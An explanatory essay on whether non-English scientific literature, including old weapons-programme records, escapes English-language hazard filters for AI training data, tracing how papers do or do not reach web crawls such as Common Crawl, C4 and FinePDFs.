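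The UN handled its own files on the same Iraqi programmes very differently. In June 2007 its inspectors, who had spent years studying Iraq's weapons and could judge what to cut, published a long history of what they had found, with the sensitive parts removed. Two days later the Security Council closed the inspection commission and ordered strict control of its archive (United Nations, *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1*, 2007).

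This caution limits historians' access to the records. The commission's spokesman told Arms Control Today that most of its documents were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive information, so it could not restrict only a few technical reports and open the rest. Members of the UN Security Council later suggested closing the "confidential" information for 30 years, according to the *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007).

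### Are old records dangerous because they are untranslated?

One argument for worrying more about untranslated records is that experts have long since examined those available in English and withdrawn the most dangerous, whereas a file in Arabic or Japanese may contain something that nobody has noticed. The Iraqi case gives this some support. But the argument holds only if the untranslated files contain a good deal of usable technical material, that material still works, and nothing similar is available in English.

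Most of the documents in these archives are probably administrative. The captured Iraqi files came largely from the security services, the military and the ruling party. Reviewers had released over 1,300 files by early April 2006, and critics are known to have objected to one file on chemical weapons and about a dozen on nuclear ones. Those 13 or so would be about 1% of the April total, and a smaller share of what was on the site in November. This is only a rough guide, because nobody checked the whole site for hazards and the reviewers had already held some files back. Most discussions of training data in other languages concern biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so only the chemical file is relevant to them.

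Age reduces the value of some records but not all. The equipment used in a 1940s programme is now dated, and civilian science has overtaken much of what its staff struggled to learn, but a method that worked then would generally work now. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the Soviet programme appears to have used American biological weapons documents declassified in the 1970s. Old records can thus help a state that already has laboratories and trained staff, but they would help a novice much less.

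The American documents were in English, and the Soviet Union had no trouble finding people to read them, which also counts against the idea that the danger lies in the lack of a translation. Nor did officials notice the problem any sooner because the documents were in English. The United States moved to reclassify many of its old biological weapons documents in 2001. In early 2002, after another report in the Times, it withdrew thousands of declassified documents, a step that even Aftergood considered probably prudent.

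Historians have made much of this history available in English, including the Khabarovsk proceedings, the Soviet memoirs and the South African hearings. They mostly aim to explain who did what and why, and the official histories deliberately omit sensitive details, so an English history of a programme is rarely equivalent to its laboratory reports. Technical reports that foreign investigators wrote at the time are more likely to be equivalent. For example, the Americans who questioned Ishii's colleagues reported in English, so an untranslated Japanese original could still have an English counterpart.

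A lack of translation is a poor sign that a record is dangerous, but it does make a dangerous record easier to miss. It is also a barrier only to readers who do not know the language, and anyone who knew Arabic could read the Iraqi files on the day they went online, even though most Americans could not. A language model trained on many languages could also process them and do some of the initial sorting for which ODNI had too few linguists, though someone would still have to specify what to look for. ODNI's reviewers knew Arabic but probably lacked the subject knowledge to do this, and a hazard filter built from English papers on the subject may not detect the same material in Arabic.

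## What it means to have no English equivalent

Whether a document in another language has an English equivalent depends on how much of its content an English text must convey to count as one. The table lists four levels, with invented numbers for a collection of 100 documents.

| Level | What exists in English | Documents (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | The whole text, including methods and data | 5 |
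| Same findings | Another paper with the same results, by the same researchers or by others | 15 |
| Abstract only | A summary of a paragraph or so, sometimes just a title | 45 |
| Nothing | No title, abstract or paper | 35 |

Of the 100 documents, 95 have no English equivalent if only a full translation counts, 80 if another paper with the same findings is enough, and 35 if an abstract is enough. Two studies of the same collection could report figures that differ by a factor of nearly three without either making a mistake.

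If an English equivalent must contain the same usable content, a document with only an abstract in English normally has none, because an abstract gives the result but rarely the procedure. A separate English paper with the same findings is harder to judge because it may omit the procedure.

Long documents may also be only partly duplicated in English. If a thesis describes ten procedures and English textbooks cover nine of them, calling the whole thesis either duplicated or unduplicated is misleading. Counting procedures instead of documents would put the unduplicated share at one in ten. Published figures mostly rest on titles and abstracts because an assistant can check for these quickly, whereas only a specialist can tell whether two papers have the same usable content.

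### Bird flu in pigs, 2004

In 2004 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was spreading through poultry in South-East Asia. By August, more than 100 million chickens had died or been slaughtered, and 26 of the 37 people known to have been infected in Vietnam and Thailand had died, as Cyranoski (2004) reported in *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals*. Virologists worried about pigs in particular, because a pig can catch human and bird flu at the same time, and the two viruses can then exchange genes.

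That January, a Chinese veterinary journal had published a paper reporting H5N1 in pigs in south-east China. A second paper, on pigs tested elsewhere, followed in May. Both papers were in Chinese, but the January journal carried short English abstracts, according to *China Confirms Presence Of Bird Flu Virus In Pigs Last Year* (2004), a report from the livestock trade site eFeedLink. The January paper's abstract ended with a call for "urgent attention" to pandemic preparedness, so the warning was probably published in English too.

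Neither the World Health Organization nor the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) noticed. On 6 February FAO announced that it had no evidence that pigs were helping to transmit the virus, according to CIDRAP News' *FAO rejects report of avian flu virus in pigs* (2004). A few infected pigs would have been relevant, though they would not have proved transmission.

The two agencies found out on 20 August, when Chen Hualan, a virologist who had co-written both papers, spoke at a conference in Beijing. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) for that day describes the evidence as a table without supporting data, and states that natural infection of pigs with H5N1 had "not been previously reported", although the January paper had come out about seven months earlier.

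Three days later, China's agriculture ministry confirmed that researchers had found the virus in pigs in 2003. It denied Chen's remark that they had found it again in 2004, and pointed out that the earlier finding had been public since the start of the year. FAO said nobody had officially reported the disease in pigs. Both statements could be true, since a journal article is not an official notification. CIDRAP News' *China confirms avian flu in pigs, but clarification needed* (2004) reports that the agencies were having the papers translated.

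Language was not the only obstacle, because a specialist paper can go unread even in its own country. A press officer at China's health ministry was as surprised as the foreigners, and Cyranoski thought the agriculture ministry seemed surprised too.

The finding was also less alarming than the talk had suggested. On 26 August a ministry official said that researchers had isolated two H5N1 strains from pigs. Both closely resembled a known duck virus, which pointed to chance infections, according to CIDRAP News' *China says no pigs currently carry avian flu virus* (2004). China later told the international animal health body that one strain came from samples taken in Fujian province in 2001. The other was the only one found in 1,936 samples collected across 14 provinces in 2003, as The Pig Site's *Avian influenza virus in pigs* (2004) reports. WHO still found the consequences difficult to assess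 because so few studies existed, and translation could not have solved that problem.

In an editorial for the science news site SciDev.Net, Dickson said the scientists were not necessarily to blame and thought it was wrong to insist that such work appear only in English-language journals. But Dickson suspected they were somewhat reluctant to put their results into the middle of an international argument.

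An English abstract evidently did little good when nobody abroad was following the journal. The case is weaker evidence that important findings stay hidden for long, because a co-author announced this one to an international audience within the year.

### A thesis that outsiders found seven years later

In April 2012 six men fell ill with pneumonia after clearing bat droppings from a copper mine in Yunnan, in south-west China, and three of them died. A postgraduate at Kunming Medical University described their symptoms and treatment in a 2013 master's thesis. The thesis attracted little attention abroad until May 2020, when a Twitter user found it on CNKI, the Chinese full-text database, and sent the link to the scientists who wrote *Lethal Pneumonia Cases in Mojiang Miners (2012) and the Mineshaft*. They read the thesis with Google Translate, and a research group later put a professional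 translation online.

A 2014 paper in English, about a virus in rats from the same mine, had mentioned the deaths but gave little clinical detail. Someone checking only whether the event appeared in English would have called the thesis duplicated, even though it contained patients' records that the paper lacked. Once people wanted those records, the thesis, which had no translation, received a full one within months.

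*How online sleuths uncovered some of the Wuhan Institute of Virology's work* (2021), a post on the conservative American blog Hot Air, reports that the same user soon found a second thesis, by a doctoral student at China's disease-control agency, that confirmed much of the first. The post adds that China then changed CNKI's access controls so that nobody could repeat the search. *China's Mojiang mine and its role in the origins of Covid-19*, an explainer in the newspaper Dawn, describes the first thesis as still available on CNKI. Both accounts could be right if the change blocked searches but still let people open pages whose addresses they already had.

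The cases of the pigs and the miners show that documents can go unnoticed, but not how often this happens, because such a case becomes known only when somebody finds the document.

### What conservation biologists found in 16 languages

Conservation biologists have come closer to measuring how often research has no English equivalent. In *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) searched Google Scholar for the words "biodiversity" and "conservation" in 16 languages. They found 75,513 documents from 2014, including books and theses, and 35.6% were not in English.

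The team then checked samples by hand. Of 95 documents found with Spanish search terms, 46 (48%) had neither an English title nor an English abstract. Of 80 found with Japanese terms, 28 (35%) had neither. A University of Cambridge press release extends this to about 13,000 documents from one year that nobody could find with English keywords, or roughly half of the 26,913 non-English documents. The Japanese rate would give about 9,400. The team did not sample Portuguese or Chinese documents, which together made up almost half of the non-English total.

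An English search can miss a Japanese paper even if it has an English title. Amano had published six peer-reviewed papers in Japanese, all with English titles. Google Scholar found all six by their Japanese titles but only two by their English titles.

These percentages cover only documents with nothing in English. The other 52% of the Spanish sample and 65% of the Japanese sample had at least an English title, but the study did not count how many also had a translation or a parallel paper. The share without usable English content could be anywhere from 48% to nearly all of the Spanish documents, and from 35% to nearly all of the Japanese documents.

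A larger project, *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021), looked at what the papers contained. Native speakers, 38 in all, checked the title and abstract of every paper in 326 journals in 16 languages, then read the promising ones in full. Because they checked all 419,679 papers, they did not depend on guessing the right keywords. They found 1,234 studies that tested whether a conservation measure works, such as putting up nest boxes, or about 3 in every 1,000 papers. A database compiled with the same criteria held 4,412 studies in English, so the other languages supplied 22% of the combined total.

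That 22% is a share of documents, and some of the researchers may have also published the same results in English. The places and species studied better show what English lacked. The team divided the map into squares of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude. Studies in other languages fell in 353 squares, and 238 of those (67%) had no English study. These studies also covered 290 species of amphibians, birds and mammals that the English ones did not, increasing the number of bird species covered by 32% but amphibian species by only 5%.

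In 10 of the 16 languages, studies tended to use weaker designs than those in English, such as measuring a result without a comparison group. A literature can therefore contain much that is new to English readers and still be less reliable on average.

#### Why laboratory methods may differ

Conservation research probably overstates how often laboratory methods lack an English equivalent, because so many of its findings concern particular places. No study of British owls could replace a Japanese test of whether people can safely relocate a threatened fish owl. Most information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese, according to *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*. *Language barriers in global bird conservation* notes that most research on China's fengshui forests, which villages preserve by tradition, is in Chinese. But a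 technique for measuring the acidity of a liquid works anywhere, so several groups can develop it independently, and only one of them has to publish in English for an equivalent to exist.

Amano made a similar distinction in an interview for Times Higher Education's *Searching English publications only 'misses vital research'* (2021), expecting comparable results mainly in fields that study "diverse targets" across many regions. Amano and colleagues also note that studies in other languages may add little on a narrow question, such as whether one measure helps one species, and much more on descriptive questions, such as where a species lives.

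However, the gap may be larger, because the 2021 search covered only peer-reviewed journals, while theses and institutional reports are more likely to be the sole account of a piece of work. Laboratory work also has its own local knowledge, such as how to manage with the equipment a provincial institute can afford. The share with no English equivalent is therefore probably lower for established methods than for conservation studies, but it could be just as high for practical detail.

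### Does leaving out other languages change medical results?

A systematic review collects all the trials of a treatment and often combines their results in a weighted average, a procedure called meta-analysis. Leaving out papers in languages other than English saves time and translation costs, so medical researchers have a practical reason to ask whether those papers matter.

To test this shortcut, researchers remove the non-English trials from finished reviews and recalculate the results. In one test they removed 31 trials, which had contributed to 40 results. In 38 results, neither the size of the effect nor its statistical significance changed markedly. The other two changed in significance, but the reviewers would have drawn the same conclusion with less certainty.

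Earlier tests were less consistent. *Expediting systematic reviews* reports that leaving out other languages made treatments look less effective in work by Jüni and colleagues, but made no significant difference in work by Moher and colleagues. The effect seems to depend a good deal on the subject. *How to conduct systematic reviews more expeditiously?* reports that Moher's team found a substantial change for complementary and alternative medicine. The GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, summarises a more recent review with the same pattern, and suggests that a greater share of the alternative-medicine studies may be in other languages. New diseases may be another exception. *Lessons from COVID-19 to future evidence synthesis efforts* argues that reviewers should not ignore other languages, because the outbreak made them more important. Many of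 the earliest papers on the disease were in Chinese.

For conventional medicine, then, trials in other languages mostly agree with the English ones. This is only weak evidence that foreign literature repeats what English already has, because the method hides exceptions. If a trial carries 5% of the weight in a meta-analysis and its result is 20 points from the average, removing it moves the average by 0.05 × 20 / 0.95, or about one point. Most of the trials removed in the exercise were small, so they had little weight. Instructions are not averaged like trial results. If only one document describes a method, a reader without it cannot learn the method from the rest of the literature.

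### Where English copies come from

Governments paid for many of the English translations of foreign science, and they were most generous when they felt threatened. In 1949 Consultants Bureau, a small New York company, began publishing a cover-to-cover English translation of a Soviet chemistry journal. The American Institute of Physics did the same for a Soviet physics journal in 1955, with money from the National Science Foundation, and federal support grew quickly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. That year the US government also set up the Joint Publications Research Service, whose freelancers translated foreign newspapers, journals and reports. Washington paid for translation abroad too, notably in Israel, with local currency earned by selling surplus food.

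Cover-to-cover translation included every paper within a journal, regardless of hazard. The research service chose items that interested officials, often military ones. Openly published Soviet work of weapons interest is therefore probably more likely than the average Soviet paper to have an English translation. However, many of these translations went to libraries on paper or microfiche and may not be online. No programme covered Chinese or Persian journals as thoroughly.

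English editions of Russian journals continued to appear after the Soviet Union dissolved. Pleiades Publishing, which has long worked with the Russian Academy of Sciences, has issued English editions of well over a hundred Russian journals. These are mostly the leading titles, and the far more numerous journals of provincial universities usually have no English edition. A translated journal often has a different name and separate identifiers, so a database can list an article and its translation as two unrelated papers. Someone counting Russian articles in that database would not see that an article listed this way has an English equivalent.

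Authors also produce copies of their own work. Editors normally reject a paper that has already appeared elsewhere, but the international rules for medical journals allow a second version in another language if both editors agree and the new version cites the original. More often, authors write two different papers from one project, perhaps a detailed report for colleagues at home and a shorter article for an international journal.

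Machine translation makes English copies on a much larger scale, and some of them have reached training data. The English C4 corpus contains only pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot that a language detector classed as English with a probability of at least 0.99. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* that the largest single source of its text was Google Patents, which uses machine translation to put patents from around the world into English. More than 10% of the Google Patents pages in C4 came from patent offices, such as Japan's, that require applications in a language other than English. That figure is an upper bound on the share that were machine-translated, because many of these offices also let applicants submit versions in other languages.

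A corpus meant to be English thus contained technical text from other languages, in patents that perhaps no human had ever translated. An English hazard filter would at least examine these patents, but it might not recognise everything in them. Software converted some of them from paper to text before translating them, and an error at either step can garble the technical terms a blocklist has to match.

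The 10% is the share of C4's Google Patents documents that came from such offices. Dodge and colleagues did not estimate the share of Japanese or Chinese patents that have an English copy in C4.

### Do important results always reach English?

Many scientists would expect all these routes together to bring anything important into English. Amano complained to Times Higher Education that researchers "blindly assume" as much. The case for that assumption, applied to weapons, has four parts:

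1. Researchers know the important work in their field, whatever language it is in.
2. They cite that work in their own papers.
3. Nearly all the documents they cite are in English.
4. Work that would help a weapon-maker is among the work that researchers consider important.

Researchers do not know all the important work. In 2004, WHO and FAO had good reason to look for reports of H5N1 in pigs, but they missed one that probably had an English abstract. Amano had difficulty finding six Japanese papers by their English titles, which suggests that ordinary searches would do no better.

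Citation is also an imperfect sign of importance, because people can cite only what they have found and, ideally, read. In the Montréal study of scholarly languages by Pradier and colleagues, more than a quarter of the references in Indonesian articles were to other Indonesian publications, although Indonesian accounted for under 3% of publications even in 2023. Scientists who can read the language evidently find work in it worth citing. But researchers who know a result in two languages will often cite the English version, so a reference to an English paper may be to a finding that was first published in Chinese. To that extent, the dominance of English in reference lists does support the argument.

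The evidence for that dominance is that 98.89% of the references in the study were to documents in English, though the rest still amount to about 16 million. The English share was lower for references to books (90.91%) and monographs (87.35%). English made up 94% of publications in 1990 and 86% in 2023, so its share of references would have been around those levels if researchers had cited papers regardless of language. Documents in other languages therefore received roughly a fifth to a thirteenth of the references that their numbers would predict.

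Missing reference lists and mislabelled languages in the databases account for part of this shortfall, so the true English share is lower than 98.89%, though probably still very high.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that what matters to scholars is also what is useful to a weapon-maker. Scholars cite discoveries and have little reason to cite a master's thesis that explains how to keep an ordinary process running. If novices most lack troubleshooting advice, some of the most useful documents may have no citations.

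The evidence better fits a more modest claim, that major discoveries usually reach English after a delay. Chinese scientists first published the structure of artemisinin, the malaria drug behind a 2015 Nobel Prize, in Chinese in 1977, and an English account of the drug followed in 1979. A striking and dangerous discovery would probably reach English before long too, but authors and foreign specialists have little reason to put a plain description of routine practice into English.

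### What good machine translation changes

In 2021 Amano and colleagues still advised reviewers to have a native speaker check machine translations, because even a few critical errors could mislead them. Translation software has since improved so much that anyone with the text of a Chinese thesis can get a readable English version in minutes. It also helps people search, since a query translated into Japanese may find papers that a search by English title misses. As long as the full text is available, a document with nothing in English is therefore much less of an obstacle for a person now than it was for the officials who waited for the bird flu papers.

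An English-only filter does not benefit from the finished model's ability to translate, because it scores pretraining documents in their original languages. To screen documents in Chinese, for example, the developer has to translate them before scoring or build a filter that works in Chinese.

Translating a corpus would be a large job, but it could take far less computation than training a model. Suppose a corpus has 50 billion tokens in languages other than English, a tenth of the web text in the main *Deep Ignorance* runs. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token. A translation model with one billion parameters would read the 50 billion tokens and write about as many, which would take some 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* model on 550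 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²². Translation would thus add around 1% to the computation, and perhaps several per cent to the cost, because hardware is less efficient at generating text than at training on it.

The developer would then have to test the filter on translated text, since Anthropic's experiment suggested that a filter that scores well on one kind of text may not do so on another. A small translation model is most likely to mistranslate rare technical terms, which are also the terms a blocklist relies on most.

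## How much reaches a web-scale crawl

A paper can drop out at many points between publication and a pretraining corpus. For Chinese papers, the largest loss probably comes at the start, because most full texts are behind a login.

A hypothetical paper on rust in irrigation pumps, from the journal of a provincial Chinese university, can enter a web-scale dataset only if its full text is at a public web address. A crawler has to find that address, have the site owner's permission to copy the file, get a reply from the server and save the whole file. Software then has to extract the text and label it as Chinese, and the developer has to keep it when removing duplicates and low-quality pages. A failure at any step keeps that copy out of the dataset, though a copy on another site may still get in.

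Nobody has followed a sample of papers from publication to a web-scale crawl. Several of the steps in between have good measurements, but these cover web pages, PDF files or government websites in general, so they apply only partly to journals and theses.

### Papers that a crawler cannot open

Some papers have no public URL. A journal may have published its early volumes only in print, and many older Russian dissertations are available only inside a library. Other papers are online but require a login or payment. A crawler has no account, so it can copy the title and abstract from a CNKI record but not the full text, unless the journal or author has also posted the paper elsewhere.

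Access rules can matter more than the size of a literature. A crawler can open most articles on Japan's J-STAGE and in Iranian journals, and some Russian articles, but most of China's literature, by far the largest of the four, is behind a paywall. No study has counted the freely readable full texts in each language, and that count would be more useful than any other single figure.

Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from pages that anyone may read. Common Crawl states that its crawler, CCBot, follows these instructions and limits how often it contacts each server. It also publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received. Such restrictions are spreading, and in about a year up to 2024 they came to cover another 5% of the text in C4, the English web corpus.

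Exclusions may have little effect on a model's general knowledge. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper that found almost no loss from respecting robots.txt. This is unsurprising, since a commonly known fact appears on thousands of sites, some of which will allow the crawler. But a crawl will miss a thesis that exists at only one address if that site excludes the crawler.

### How much Common Crawl collects

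According to Common Crawl, its October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages and takes up 371 tebibytes (about 408 terabytes) uncompressed. The October 2025 crawl was larger, with 2.61 billion pages. Common Crawl describes every monthly crawl as a sample of the web.

In February 2026, Common Crawl collected 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts, an average of only about 46 pages per host (Common Crawl, 2026). A Chinese science journal that published the average of 227 papers a year would have about 4,500 after 20 years. A crawl that took 46 pages from its website would get about 1% of them, even if every page were a paper. Some large sites supply far more than 46 pages, though, and many small ones supply only one.

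CCBot uses links to decide which pages to fetch first. It relies mainly on a measure called harmonic centrality, which for a site x is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from another site y to x, and the sum runs over all other sites. A site scores highly if much of the web is only a few links away. A national portal such as J-STAGE should do well on this measure. The server of a provincial university, which few sites link to, should do badly, so the paper on irrigation pumps starts at a disadvantage even if it is free to read.

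Repeated crawls make up for some of this. About 30% of the addresses in the February crawl, or 626 million, were new to the archive, which Common Crawl has been building since 2008. A developer who combines many crawls therefore gets much more than one who uses a single month. C4 came from one crawl, whereas FineWeb-2, a newer corpus of web text in languages other than English, came from nearly 100. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has also invited speakers of other languages to suggest websites for the crawler to visit.

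### Page shares by language

Common Crawl publishes each language's share of pages for every crawl. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, quote the March 2026 figures for Japanese and Chinese, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) quotes the July figure for Persian. The Russian share comes from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), which does not name the crawl but used other data from late 2025. The last column gives the number of FineWeb-2 documents in each language, as listed in *Apertus*.

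| Language | Share of HTML pages | Crawl | Documents in FineWeb-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.5% | Probably late 2025 | 605 million |
| Japanese | 5.72% | March 2026 | 376 million |
| Chinese | 4.99% | March 2026 | 578 million |
| Persian | 0.70% | July 2026 | 51 million |

English made up 40.6% of the crawl in July 2026. Language shares vary slightly from crawl to crawl. Chinese and Japanese are each 5.6% in the source used for the Russian share.

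A language's share of the pages in a crawl is a poor guide to how much scholarly text the crawl contains in that language, although it is a good guide to how well models handle the language. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models on translation in 29 languages and found that quality closely followed the logarithm of a language's share, with a correlation of 0.86.

Common Crawl's language statistics do not measure how much scholarly literature the crawl holds in each language, mainly because they leave out PDFs, the usual format of a scholarly paper. The language detector runs only on HTML, so a Japanese thesis in PDF does not count towards the Japanese share. The statistics also give every page equal weight, whatever its length or subject, so a shop's page for a kettle counts as much as a full article. A journal's HTML pages may contain only abstracts and tables of contents.

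A language's share of web pages can be a poor guide to the size of its scholarly literature. In the March figures, French has about four times as many pages as Indonesian (4.61% against 1.10%), but in the Montréal study of scholarly publishing, Indonesian had about two and a half times as many papers as French in 2023.

Raw page totals can also mislead about how much scientific literature a crawl contains. If 5% of the HTML pages in the October crawl are in Chinese, it has nearly 100 million Chinese pages, well above the number of Chinese journal articles in CNKI, but it could still lack the full text of every CNKI article. Persian totals can mislead in the same way, because Persian web text comes mostly from news sites and blogs.

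### Chinese websites that do not answer from abroad

A page can be free, public and open to crawlers and still fail to load from another country. In November 2025, Brussee (2026, *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*) tested all 13,508 official government websites in China. The requests went through home internet connections in 14 places, including Shanghai for comparison. Each site got three attempts of up to 15 seconds.

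From Shanghai, 91.3% of the sites opened normally. About two-thirds opened from Hong Kong and Taiwan. Everywhere else the figure was below half, ranging from 46.7% in the Netherlands to 49.7% in South Africa, so visitors in those places could not open a little under half of the sites that worked in Shanghai.

About 10% of the sites explicitly geo-blocked, refusing requests because of the country they came from. Most of these had servers that rejected foreign visitors, and the rest kept foreign computers from looking up the site's numerical address. Timeouts were much more common, affecting 38% to 40% of requests from outside mainland China. Brussee traced one such request from the Netherlands. It entered China fairly quickly, then bounced between machines inside the country without reaching the server. Brussee attributes most of the timeouts to poor network connections rather than policy.

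The deliberate blocking is inconsistent. At least 51 sites under the government of Anhui province refuse foreign visitors, as does the Chinese-language site of the Supreme People's Court, but many other bodies do not block them. According to Brussee, the central government inspects official websites every year and fails any that leak secrets or provoke serious public criticism, but does not check whether they open abroad. This gives local officials a reason to block foreign visitors and little reason not to, which Brussee presents as a plausible motive but not a proven cause.

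This is direct evidence about technical reports that Chinese agencies post on their own websites, but only indirect evidence about journals. Journal editors do not face the inspections that agencies do, and they gain from foreign readers and citations, so deliberate blocking is probably less common. Many journals also share a few large platforms, so one platform's rules can matter more than the average across thousands of small sites. The network failures probably apply to journals more closely than the blocking does, because they can affect a server in China regardless of what its owner wants.

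A crawler's results could also differ from Brussee's. The study used home connections because websites may treat requests from large data centres as spam, so a crawler running in a data centre might connect less often. But a crawler that returns every month has more than three chances to connect.

Russian authorities also began blocking foreign access to many government websites after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly to stop attacks that overload a site with traffic. Nobody has published a comparable test of Russian, Japanese or Iranian journal sites.

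### The suspension of CNKI's theses

In April 2023, CNKI suspended foreign access to its theses, statistical yearbooks and a census collection. CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library, attributes the suspension to a Chinese government audit of the platform. Brussee adds that the internet regulator cited a cybersecurity review, and that CNKI's limits did not involve geo-blocking. A platform that sells subscriptions can instead restrict foreign readers through their accounts and licences.

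Access began to return in mid-March 2024, and the theses were fully available again by April. CNKI's journals had stayed online throughout the audit, although CNKI temporarily withdrew some articles because of a separate copyright review. The census and the yearbooks came back at new web addresses, and the old links no longer work.

The suspension probably had little effect on web crawls, though it attracted much attention abroad. The theses were behind a subscription before April 2023 and are behind one now, so a public crawler could never copy them. The suspension mattered more for people, because for almost a year foreign subscribers could not use CNKI to find, translate or cite a thesis, all of which are ways for its content to reach the open web in English. This loss was uneven, since the University of California subscribes only to thesis series in the humanities and social sciences.

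### What happens to PDF files

If the journal posts the irrigation paper for free, it will most likely be as a PDF. Until recently, the format alone would have kept the paper out of most public training corpora. The plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies for language research contain only text from HTML pages, and developers who worked from the raw crawl mostly ignored other formats too.

The best evidence on PDFs comes from *FinePDFs* (2025), in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes building a corpus entirely from PDFs. The corpus has more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. PDFs make up about 0.6% of the crawl, which would be about 13 million files in a crawl the size of October 2026's. Hugging Face later counted "tens of millions" in the April 2026 crawl, so the share may have risen. The documents in FinePDFs are also long. Their median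 length is about 5,300 characters, roughly twice that of the web corpora Hugging Face compared them with, and the longest 5% exceed 68,000.

Common Crawl kept only the first megabyte of any file until 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 megabytes. In one crawl from early 2023, truncation affected about 2% of HTML files but 25.6% of PDFs. Losing the end of a file is worse for a PDF than for a web page, because the index that software uses to find each part of a PDF is usually in the last few lines, so a PDF that is 90% complete may not open.

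Theses and scanned papers are the most likely to be cut off. If a scanned page takes up 100 kilobytes, a 1-megabyte limit allows 10 pages and a 5-megabyte limit allows 50, so the new limit would keep most scanned articles whole but still cut off a 100-page thesis. A computer-typed thesis with few pictures might fit under either limit.

Hugging Face tried to download the truncated files again from their original addresses. It retrieved 162 million of the 303 million (53%), and 137 million of those were still PDFs. The success rate fell sharply for older crawls because so many of the links no longer worked. A developer who works only from Common Crawl's own copies would have only the truncated versions of these files.

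The next problem is extracting the text. A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page, but doesn't reliably mark paragraphs, columns or reading order. A scan contains only a picture, so software has to recognise each character. Doing this for every file would have cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a small classifier to pick out the files that needed it, about 29% of the total. Extraction failed completely for 14% of these, compared with 1% of the others.

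A file that passes this step may still contain errors. On about 0.1% of pages, the recognition model produced a fluent, made-up paragraph for a blank page or a picture, and Hugging Face removed the cases it could identify. Ordinary misreadings are harder to spot, and in a technical document a wrong digit or unit can spoil a whole procedure.

| Step | Files before | Files after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
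| Downloading truncated files again | 303.2 million | 137.3 million | 45% |
| Recognising text in scanned files | 368.8 million | 318.2 million | 86% |
| Extracting text from other files | 918.5 million | 909.8 million | 99% |
| Removing exact copies (English) | 582.7 million | 363.7 million | 62% |
| Removing spam (English) | 363.7 million | 313.4 million | 86% |
| Removing near-copies (English) | 313.4 million | 206.9 million | 66% |
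| Selecting "educational" files (English, optional) | 206.9 million | 23.0 million | 11% |

For the later steps, Hugging Face published these counts only for English. It made most of its technical choices by testing on English text, but it also checked French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese and found no serious drop in quality.

Chinese PDFs appear to be scarce in the crawl. When Hugging Face trained test models on the educational selection, it left out Chinese and Arabic for lack of text but apparently kept French and Russian, even though Chinese has more web pages than French. The English sites that contributed the most PDFs include arXiv and several scientific publishers. The leading sources in other languages include Czech and Dutch university repositories, Japanese ministries and, for Chinese, a site that publishes the filings of listed companies. A crawl can therefore contain many Chinese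 PDFs but few Chinese scientific papers.

### Wrong labels, duplicates and quality scores

Developers usually sort text by language first, so a wrong label can cause a paper to be processed incorrectly or dropped from the corpus. English abstracts, which cause many of OpenAlex's errors, can also confuse software that reads the full text, as can English references and pages of formulas. Hugging Face found that its labelling software worked poorly on tables and symbols, so it temporarily removed them before labelling the text.

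The software gives each document a score for its most likely language, and the developer chooses the minimum score to accept. Hugging Face chose these thresholds to maximise

F = 1.01PR / (0.01P + R),

where P is the precision of the label and R is its recall. The formula strongly favours precision. A threshold that is right 99% of the time but finds only half of the documents in a language scores 0.98, while one with 95% on both counts scores 0.95. By this rule, it is better to miss half of the Persian documents than to let a few more Turkish ones in. Hugging Face did not simply delete the documents that fell short. It tried the next most likely language where appropriate, and filed some under "unknown". A developer who downloads only the Persian files would miss any Persian documents that ended up elsewhere.

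Language-labelling faults can go unnoticed for a long time. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes a collection of Chinese, Persian and Russian news from Common Crawl, which researchers use to test search engines. After two years of use, the organisers discovered that a language-identification problem in 1,157 of the 16,951 source files had excluded 765,299 Chinese documents, 317,392 Persian ones and 3,410,884 Russian ones. The Russian collection was barely affected because the organisers already had more Russian text than they wanted. The other two would probably have included about half of their missing documents, making the Chinese collection about 13% larger and the Persian one about 8% larger. News is easier to label than science, so the losses may be greater for journals.

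A benchmark from Common Crawl and several partners, released in 2026, now tests labelling software on real web text in 109 languages.

In the English part of FinePDFs, removing duplicates accounted for 87% of the files lost between language labelling and the finished corpus. Yet this step loses the least knowledge, because one copy of each document normally survives.

Near-copies need more care, because similar documents can differ in the details. Hugging Face compared documents by a method called MinHash, which estimates s, the share of short phrases in two documents that both contain. With its settings, the chance that the software treats the two as copies is about

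1 − (1 − s¹⁰)³².

The chance that the comparison removes one of two documents is 97% if they share 80% of their phrases and 3% if they share half. A thesis and an article condensed to a tenth of its length would share at most a tenth of their phrases, so both would almost certainly stay. The comparison might remove one of two editions of the same laboratory manual. Hugging Face ran it separately for each language, so a Japanese paper and its English translation cannot be treated as duplicates of each other.

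Quality filtering causes a more serious loss of specialist work. To build the educational selection, Hugging Face had a language model score samples on their value for teaching, then trained smaller models to reproduce its scores and kept the top 10% in each of 70 languages. The scoring instructions favour material for primary and grade school and reserve the highest marks for text without advanced concepts. The irrigation paper and most theses would score poorly.

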